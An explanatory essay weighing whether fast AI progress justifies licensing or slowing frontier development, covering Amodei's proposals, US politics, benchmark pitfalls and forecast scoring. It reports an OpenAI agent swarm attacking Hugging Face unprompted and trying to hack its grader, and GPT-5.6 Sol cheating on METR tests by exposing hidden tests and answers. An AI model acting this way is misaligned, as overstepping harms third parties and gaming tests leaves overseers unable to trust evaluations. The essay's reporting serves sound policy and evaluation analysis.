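# Fast AI progress as a reason for licensing or restraint: how to tell surprise from evidence

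## The decision, and the argument from fast progress

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Only a few companies build such models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The models have improved quickly. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that four years earlier the models could barely write a coherent line of code, and says that they now write most of the code at the major AI companies. Such gains have often come sooner than people expected. Many people now treat that record as a reason for governments to license the development of these models, or for someone to slow or stop it.

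### The position in December 2026

In September 2026, Amodei asked his own industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first, he wrote, was that AI had advanced far faster since about the summer because AI systems had started to help build their successors. The full form of this, in which AI systems build better ones with little or no human work, is called recursive self-improvement. The second reason was an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of the company's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked, and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

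Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed that the frontier needs pacing, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply amounts to support for the whole plan. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both looking ahead to share offerings, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), though OpenAI had postponed its own for the year. These men are interested parties when they describe the power and danger of their own products. Alarm advertises those products and may bring rules that burden smaller rivals most, but a real slowdown would reduce revenue.

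On 30 November, Amodei followed his appeal with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal statute with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

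The White House rejects binding limits. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes this to the contest with China, in which President Trump sees AI leadership as a central prize and light regulation as the way to keep it. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him telling Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". The administration instead has an accord with six companies, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Under deadlines the two sides set on 3 December, the companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.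 The government's framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished it in August but had not published it.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate when the new Congress arrives in January. More than half of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. These majorities can pass a bill but are too small to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, supporters would still need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*,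 quotes a professor of public affairs who expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, and a professor of public policy who thinks some Republicans may cooperate, having seen the consequences of inaction. A binding federal law in 2027 therefore looks possible but rather unlikely. Lau and colleagues note that states may act sooner.

### Licensing, disclosure, audit and liability

Licensing makes it illegal to begin an activity without permission from an authority, which can refuse or withdraw that permission. For a frontier model, the licensed activity could be training, use inside the company, or release to the public. The choice matters because a developer who needs a licence only for release can still train a model and use it to develop the next one.

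The mark of a licence is what happens when the authority does nothing. Under a licensing rule the company waits. Under a power to stop, the company goes ahead and the government has to act in order to halt it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains a power to stop: as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Amodei's proposals sit somewhere between the two. In June he took as his pattern the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines may fly them. He wanted compulsory outside tests, and a government power to block release if the results showed unacceptable risk. In November, Stanton reports, he extended the blocking power to training and internal use. The test would be a precondition,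 but refusal would still need a decision by the government. (His November text does speak of organisations that the government would "license". Those are the testers.)

A disclosure rule requires a developer to report certain things but lets it proceed whatever the report contains. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are disclosure rules. Amodei says his company backed such laws first because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a stricter law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks disclosure is not enough.

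In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer's account is true. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators with access much like an employee's. This would amount to a standing audit, and Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. A bad audit result stops nothing unless a law attaches a consequence to it. The blogger thezvi makes this objection to most of the November plan in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and adds that the companies are already giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

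Under liability law, a developer that fails to take reasonable care pays for the harm that follows, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make it careful beforehand. That incentive weakens where the damage would exceed what the company could pay. In a passage that thezvi quotes with approval, Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and he does not want obeying the regulations to be enough by itself to make a company immune from liability.

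A licensing scheme will usually include the other three, since an authority needs reports and audits to decide whether to grant a license, and people can still sue a licensed company. Anyone who argues for licensing therefore has to show what requiring permission adds to them.

### Restraint and its degrees

Restraint is any deliberate decision by one company, several companies or states to develop AI more slowly than they could. A pause is restraint that stops a defined activity for a time or until some condition is met. Pacing is restraint that slows development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The same decision can be both, because a laboratory that postpones a single training run pauses that run while pacing its development as a whole.

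The mildest form of restraint is for one company to hold back alone. Anthropic says that it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's aims and behavior match what its makers intend), and that it now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on its successors. The next step is agreement among companies, though Amodei concedes that some forms of this raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

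States can impose more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may be used to help develop a stronger one. The article also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities and that people could not control. Agreements between states would go furthest, and they also vary in strength. ABC News reports that Amodei lists three in order of difficulty, starting with a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then shared testing before release, then an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement. An international ban on building superintelligence would go beyond anything on his list.

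Licensing and restraint overlap but are not the same. An authority restrains an applicant by refusing a licence, but if it grants every application, it does little more than make developers wait.

### The argument in four steps

People who appeal to fast progress seldom write the argument out. In full it has four premises:

1. Capability rose faster than people expected.
2. The new capability raises expected harm.
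3. Existing safeguards do not cover the added harm.
4. The proposed measure would lower harm by more than it costs.

So the measure is warranted.

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them. A possible $300 billion loss adds $3 billion to the total if its probability is 1 per cent, but only $30 million if its probability is one in 10,000. In his September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no probability for this. Until someone does, the scenario is a reason to investigate, but it can't be included in a calculation of expected harm.

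In premise 3, a safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model, such as monitoring, training the model to refuse certain requests, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A dangerous ability adds little harm if the safeguard against it works, so the premise needs evidence about the safeguards as well as the model.

Premise 4 holds when *H*₀ − *H*₁ > *C*, where *H*₀ is expected harm under present rules, *H*₁ is expected harm with the measure in force, and *C* is the loss the measure causes. That loss includes the delay to medicines and other benefits, and any harm that follows if a less careful developer takes the lead. A measure that passes this test may still not be the best choice, because another measure with a smaller *C* might do better. The best choice is the option with the largest value of *H*₀ − *H*₁ − *C*,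 including the option of keeping present rules, for which the value is zero.

Surprise is the gap between an observed gain and the gain judged likely in a stated forecast. It bears directly only on premise 1. If everyone saw the gain coming, premise 1 is false, but the measure is still warranted as long as the other three premises hold. Nothing follows about licences or pauses if premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false, meaning that capability exceeded every forecast but nobody is in more danger than before. A missed forecast may still matter indirectly, for instance where engineers designed a safeguard for the weaker model they had expected, but that link needs a separate argument.

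The public dispute bears this out. Hardly anyone in it contests the speed of AI progress, so better evidence of that speed would not change the positions of Trump, Amodei or Casar. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that America leads the world in "superintelligence", and called it the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution. He disagrees with Amodei about premises 2 and 4, because he thinks the technology is almost completely good and that regulation would stifle it. Amodei accepts premise 4 for pacing but rejects it for a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large, and companies can build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes the last of these. Casar accepts premise 4 for a ban.

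### Surprise and pace

Pace is how fast capability rises, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Writers on both sides treat pace and surprise as the same thing, and two hypothetical cases show why that is a mistake.

Suppose everyone correctly forecasts that the length of task an AI model can complete will double every four months, and that a thorough outside test of a model's safeguards takes eight months. By the time the result comes in, the newest models can handle tasks four times as long as the tested model could. The safeguards are then out of date even though the forecast was correct.

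In the other case, a new model reads damaged medieval handwriting better than any palaeographer, contrary to all forecasts. The gain is real and large, and it astonishes historians, but it gives no one a reason to restrict the model.

Amodei's case rests mostly on pace. In June he wrote that people in his position "could see clearly where the exponential was going", and he cited more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws, the regularities that link more computing power to better performance. By his account, the people surprised were policymakers who looked only at what AI could do at the time. The same gain can therefore surprise a legislator even if a laboratory forecast it. But Amodei is an interested party, and only a dated prediction could confirm his memory of having foreseen the progress. He worries that Congress can take several years to act while the models change completely,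 which would trouble him just as much if every legislator had seen the same evidence.

The absence of surprise also doesn't show that a model is safe. Suppose forecasters predict that by a certain year a model will be able to help an amateur make a pathogen. If such a model arrives that year, the forecast was accurate and the danger is as large as they feared. Often nobody has made a forecast about the ability that matters, so there is no prediction to compare with the result, and people may not have thought to guard against that ability either.

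The four premises need different evidence. Sound measurements and dated forecasts settle premise 1, and checking them comes first because a gain that is only an artefact of the test cannot support the argument. The next question is whether a missed forecast supports premises 2 and 3 at all. Direct evidence for those two comes from trials of how much a model helps people do harm, records of incidents, and attempts to break safeguards. Judging premise 4 requires examining what a licensing scheme would contain, what companies do when they hold back voluntarily, and what states can enforce, and then which measurable conditions would start and end a restriction. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that Amodei says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", is a recent case on which to test all four premises.

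## Checking that a capability gain is real and was not foreseen

Premise 1, that capability rose faster than people expected, depends on both a measurement and a forecast. It can fail if a score rose only because the testers changed their software, or if the gain was real but forecasters had predicted it a year earlier. Checking the measurement comes first, because the forecast matters only if the gain is real.

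### The test set-up

A model needs a harness to take a test. The harness is software that presents each problem, records what the model has done and carries out the actions the model chooses. A different harness can change the score a great deal even when the model is the same.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) made up of small turn-based games. Players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves, and people can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows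 long. The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already found the cause in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the set-up that gives its model a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same effect.

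Press reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these results came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had printed the comparison too. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. More than a third of the apparent gain therefore came from the mismatched comparison, but the remaining gain is still very large.

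Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes, and neither is the "true" one. Measuring how fast models are improving requires keeping the harness fixed, as ARC Prize does when it compares companies. The score from the better harness is usually the relevant one for judging danger, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would not choose a harness that makes it forget.

### The scoring rule

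METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, records how often it finishes each one, and works out from this the length at which it would succeed half the time.

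When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests' contents. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest and most informative tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

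Several recent estimates have time horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours, which comes from how cheating is scored, equals about a year and a half of progress. Anyone who reports only one of the three numbers is making that scoring choice for the reader.

METR still concludes that Sol is not far beyond other leading models, based on the other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a sensible judgement about Sol, but it doesn't help show whether progress has departed from the trend, because it relies partly on that trend. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that allowed OpenAI to review its text, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

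### Faulty and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix bugs in real open-source software. Each fix is graded on tests the model has not seen and must pass all of them. OpenAI made this version in 2024, when software engineers reviewed 1,699 earlier problems and kept 500, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using it.

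OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Some tests insist on details that the problem never mentions. One, for instance, looks for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for extra features that nobody had asked for. That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, and if they really are impossible an honest model can't score much above 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 six months before. Some of that apparent slowdown was simply the test running out. (The audit covered only problems that o3 found hard, so the fault rate among the other 362 is unknown.)

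Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The benchmark's problems come from public code, which ends up in training data. OpenAI had one of its models question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of the original repairs or the wording of problems. Gemini could do so when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems (6 per cent of the benchmark) that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on the release notes of the software it was repairing.

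OpenAI recommended that everyone move to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, which could be cited as striking evidence for premise 1. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which investigators judged about 30 per cent of the problems to be broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

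The two figures can't both be taken at face value. If 30 per cent of the problems were impossible, no model could score more than 70, so models must have passed faulty problems amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those problems have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. In other cases a model may have guessed what the hidden tests required or seen the answer in training, and OpenAI did find some leaks, though fewer than before. We can still calculate a minimum for the real gain. The human reviewers, who were stricter than the automated ones, rejected 34.1 per cent of the problems. Even if the best model passed all of those, it also passed sound problems amounting to 46 per cent of the benchmark, twice the total score of eight months earlier. At least 23 of the 57 points gained therefore came from sound problems, though leaks could account for part of that too.

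### All-or-nothing metrics

Even a test with no faults can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the grader gives credit only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability *p*³⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps in 30 | Chance of solving the problem |
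|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Between the first row and the second, single-step accuracy improves by 7 percentage points and the success rate rises almost tenfold. A weaker model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time would solve about one problem in 800. It would very probably score zero on a 100-problem test, and anyone looking only at the scores would think it had none of the ability.

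The leap can still be important. A burglar who can get past nine locks out of ten gets nothing from a building with thirty locks in his way, and the owner is right to care about the day he can open them all. The consequences depend on success at the whole task, but accuracy on the steps is the better guide to what is coming because it was rising before the leap.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

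This arithmetic was central to a dispute that began in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and listed dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and its developers suspected that its design caused this. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

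Many people read the paper as a warning that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without notice. Wei and colleagues had mentioned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but they doubted that this fully explained the results. Sudden gains also appeared on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get a chain of steps right.

The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way of scoring explains nearly all of it. A model's log-perplexity, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls smoothly as models grow. The chance of getting any one piece right therefore rises smoothly, and the chance of getting a whole string right is that chance raised to the power of the number of pieces, as in the table above. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits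 instead of by whole answers, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed cases appeared under two ways of scoring, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large multiple-choice exams with measures that give partial credit, and still found that performance began to climb only once the model's prediction error had fallen below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. If four models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the formula would not detect a jump, though most people would call the last step one.

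Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think both sides missed the role of chance. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, identical except for the random numbers used to start training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could add numbers longer than any in their training and those that could not, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But a laboratory normally trains only one large model at each size, so it sees a failure followed by a success. The two groups also appeared when the researchers gave partial credit for answers, and when they retrained parts of small existing language models 80 times. Nobody can afford to repeat the experiment with a frontier model, so whether chance matters as much there is unknown.

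Premise 1 depends less on whether a jump is "real" than on whether anyone could have predicted it, and the record on prediction is mixed. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that average performance across many benchmarks is fairly predictable, while performance on single tasks is noisy. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple scaling trend only 39 per cent of the time.

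But forecasting methods are improving. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to forecast a large model's score from small models that cannot yet do the task. The researchers give the small models hints, such as part of a worked solution, to lift their scores above zero. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, much as it does with model size, so the researchers can fit one curve to both and estimate what a large model would score without help. In one test, they used models trained with at most a thousandth of the target model's computing power. The target model scored 25.9 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. Their forecast was within 3 points of that score, while the usual method's was 13 points too low. However, they tested the method only on models that already existed, and it needs either worked solutions or a stronger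 model to supply the hints, both of which may be unavailable for a skill that no one has thought to test.

A sudden gain can be an artefact of scoring, the result of luck in training, or something a better method would have forecast, and calling it "emergent" does not show which.

### Scoring a forecast

Once the gain is confirmed, establishing what people had expected requires a forecast written before the result, with a date, a precise statement of what would count as each outcome, and a probability for each.

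Suppose that in January a forecaster predicts the best score on some benchmark in December. She gives 20 per cent to a score below 40, 50 per cent to one between 40 and 60, 25 per cent to one between 60 and 80, and 5 per cent to anything higher. The score turns out to be 85, which is a surprise for her because she gave scores above 80 only a 5 per cent chance. Surprise is commonly measured by the logarithmic score, −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Her logarithmic score is 4.3, while a rival who had put 50 per cent on a benchmark score above 80 would get 1. Somebody who had said only that progress would be "fast" can't be scored, because that forecast doesn't give a probability for any outcome.

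One bad miss proves little, because things with a 5 per cent chance happen one time in twenty. Showing a bias takes a set of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster names, for each of ten benchmarks, a score that she thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of being beaten. If she is right about the odds, we should expect about one of the ten scores to be beaten. Four or more would be beaten only about once in 80 times if the benchmarks were independent, but one strong new model raises many scores together, so the evidence of bias is weaker than that figure suggests.

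Memory is a poor substitute for a written record of predictions. The forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence had felt in earlier years that she tended to underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI would be in practice, but she had written down no clear predictions to check. In December 2024 she registered her predictions for 2025 in a survey covering benchmarks, risk levels, revenue and public attention. They turned out to be somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the opposite of her earlier impression.

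ARC Prize also recalls, in its account of Astra, that before the launch of ARC-AGI-3 it expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people to finish a game. Astra then used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The surprise may well be genuine, but without a probability for the earlier expectation, nobody can tell how large it was.

Measurement problems also make it hard to tell whether a gain was foreseen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 survey that asked people to forecast METR's time horizon. Suppose a respondent had given a 5 per cent chance to a horizon above 100 hours by the summer. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol passed that threshold would depend entirely on how the scorers treated cheating. A forecast therefore has to name the scoring rule and the harness as well as the benchmark.

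### What forecasters got right and wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel supplies much of the evidence that AI progress has been faster than expected. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in predicting world events. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, earlier work from 2025 found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks, two of them in mathematics and general knowledge. The panel's median forecasts for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were also too low, and the Institute thinks recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

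But the panellists disagreed a lot, which the median does not show. A quarter of the superforecasters expected the best model to solve at least 60 per cent of those programming problems by 2030. A result that surprises the median panellist may be close to what they predicted. Anyone who cites the panel to show that "experts were surprised" should say how many were.

AI progress has sometimes been slower than forecasters expected. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research within two years. They based part of the forecast on METR's trend in time horizons, which they extended to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does any programming task as well as a leading company's best engineer, and far faster. They revised the forecast a month later, and the changes lengthened the timeline "noticeably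 but not greatly", according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it estimated that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65 per cent of the forecast pace.

In early 2026, the same people found progress faster than they had forecast, after finding it slower the year before. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, brought forward his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. (The project defines this milestone as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) Part of the change came from new models, but part came from the project's switch to a revised version of METR's tests, and part from changes that Kokotajlo and a colleague had made to some of their own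 estimates.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have moved their dates for general AI later even as models improved. In late July 2026, their median dates were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a fuller one. When forecasters push a date back during rapid progress, either they had expected even faster progress or they have become stricter about what counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median year of 2050, assuming such a system arrives this century, but their question uses a more demanding definition, which accounts for part of the gap.

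Wording can mislead even the people who run a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report after a reader showed, in the discussion of its panel's launch, that it had misinterpreted one question. The question asked respondents to predict how other people would judge the outcome, not to estimate its probability.

Very few public claims about surprise draw on records of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, joined two other organisations to score the survey in which the Planned Obsolescence forecaster had taken part. In their write-up, they complain that papers often describe progress as fast, but hardly any state how fast it was or whether people saw it coming. On the evidence so far, premise 1 is true of the typical expert's predictions on several well-known benchmarks, but false of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. Revenue exceeded the forecast of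 at least one careful forecaster whose benchmark predictions had been too high.

### Did 2026 leave the trend?

A trend can serve as a forecast if its starting date is stated. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. By September 2026 the older rate would have raised the best score to about 159 and the newer rate to about 166, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

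On this measure, 2026 continued a faster trend that had begun in 2024. Only people who had missed the change of pace and were still extrapolating from 2023 had good reason to be surprised by Astra. Flaws in the benchmarks that make up an index also affect the index, but a bad benchmark has less effect when it is one of many.

METR's figures also show an acceleration, but its size depends on the trend's start date. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, or a factor of 17 a year, and at about 196 days since 2019, or a factor of less than 4 a year. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, or a factor of 8 a year.

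It is much harder to tell from time horizons whether 2026 itself broke with the trend. In November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called that an on-trend improvement. If time horizons doubled every four months, OpenAI's models would be expected to reach about 9 hours seven months later. If they doubled every 89 days, the figure would be about 14 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours falls between the two, but the other ways of scoring it give 71 and 270 hours, far above both. The comparison is rough in any case because METR changed its set of tasks in the meantime. METR also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and at least one other model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached that limit.

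Amodei's claim in September was narrower, since he dated the speed-up to about the summer. Epoch's index neither confirms nor refutes this. At the pace since 2024, the index rises about 3 or 4 points in two or three months, so doubling that pace over the summer would have added only a few more points by September. One new model scoring a few points high or low could hide such a speed-up or look like one.

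Progress can look more dramatic on a single benchmark. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change", and on ARC-AGI-3 it was one. But choosing the benchmark after seeing the results can make ordinary progress look like a break in the trend. If progress is exactly on trend, each of 20 independent tests still has a 5 per cent chance of landing in the top twentieth of its forecast range, and the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. A writer who reports whichever test moved most will therefore find a break in most years, even if progress never leaves the trend.

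The way benchmarks are introduced and retired makes this worse. Designers build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and have plenty of room to rise. ARC-AGI-3, for example, was the third in a series in which each test had to be harder than the one before. Meanwhile, people stop discussing old benchmarks once models come close to full marks, which is also when scores stop rising. The best protection is to list the tests before the results come in, with the harness and scoring rule for each, and then report every result, including those that barely changed.

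## What surprise shows about danger, and what it does not

When a new model beats a dated forecast and the measurement holds up under checking, premise 1 is true. This doesn't settle whether the new capability raises expected harm (premise 2) or whether existing safeguards fail to cover the increase (premise 3). The beaten forecast might be evidence that the model is dangerous, or it might show that people cannot predict AI well enough to rely on their present precautions. The second argument is stronger, but it supports less than people often claim.

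### Surprise as evidence of danger

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, even if it is surprising.

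The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real model. A model starts with a 10 per cent probability of causing serious harm under present safeguards. Harmless models often beat forecasts too, so this example assumes that a harmful model does so 60 per cent of the time and a harmless one 50 per cent. A harmful model is then 1.2 times as likely to beat a forecast, and seeing a model do so raises the probability of harm from 10 to about 12 per cent. Testers who try to break the safeguards are assumed to succeed with 75 per cent of harmful models and 15 per cent of harmless ones. They are then five times as likely to succeed with a harmful model, so a success would raise the probability of harm from 10 to about 36 per cent.

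| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 10% |
| Forecast beaten | 1.2 | 12% |
| Forecast not beaten | 0.8 | 8% |
| Safeguard test failed | 5 | 36% |
| Safeguard test passed | 0.29 | 3% |

It would take nine beaten forecasts to match one failed test, and even then only if the nine were independent, which they rarely are.

The ratio can be much higher than 1.2 if the forecast was about a dangerous skill, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. But people should worry about the skill itself. Once the model exists, a forecaster who expected the skill all along has the same reason for concern as her surprised colleagues. She had already taken the danger into account, and their surprise measures how far their opinion had to move to match hers.

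People can also draw the wrong lesson from a surprise. Before 1997, some thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with methods that were good for little else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, says in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the lesson was mostly that chess was easier than people had thought. He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the program that later mastered the board game Go, because it used fairly general methods. He also points out that the first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so early successes make progress look greater than it is.

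### Forecast errors and the safety margin

The better argument from surprise is that repeated forecasting misses show that predictions of AI capability are unreliable. That is a reason to leave a larger margin of safety, as an engineer does when the load on a bridge can't be predicted.

How much stronger depends on the size and direction of the errors. For example, a regulator might have to decide today what level of model capability next year's safeguards should be able to handle. The forecast is 170 points on a capability scale, with a claimed standard error of 3 points. If errors follow a bell curve, safeguards designed for 175 points leave a 5 per cent chance that capability will exceed what they can handle. If past misses show that the true standard error is 6 points, the regulator has to design for 180 to keep the chance at 5 per cent, even though the forecast is still 170.

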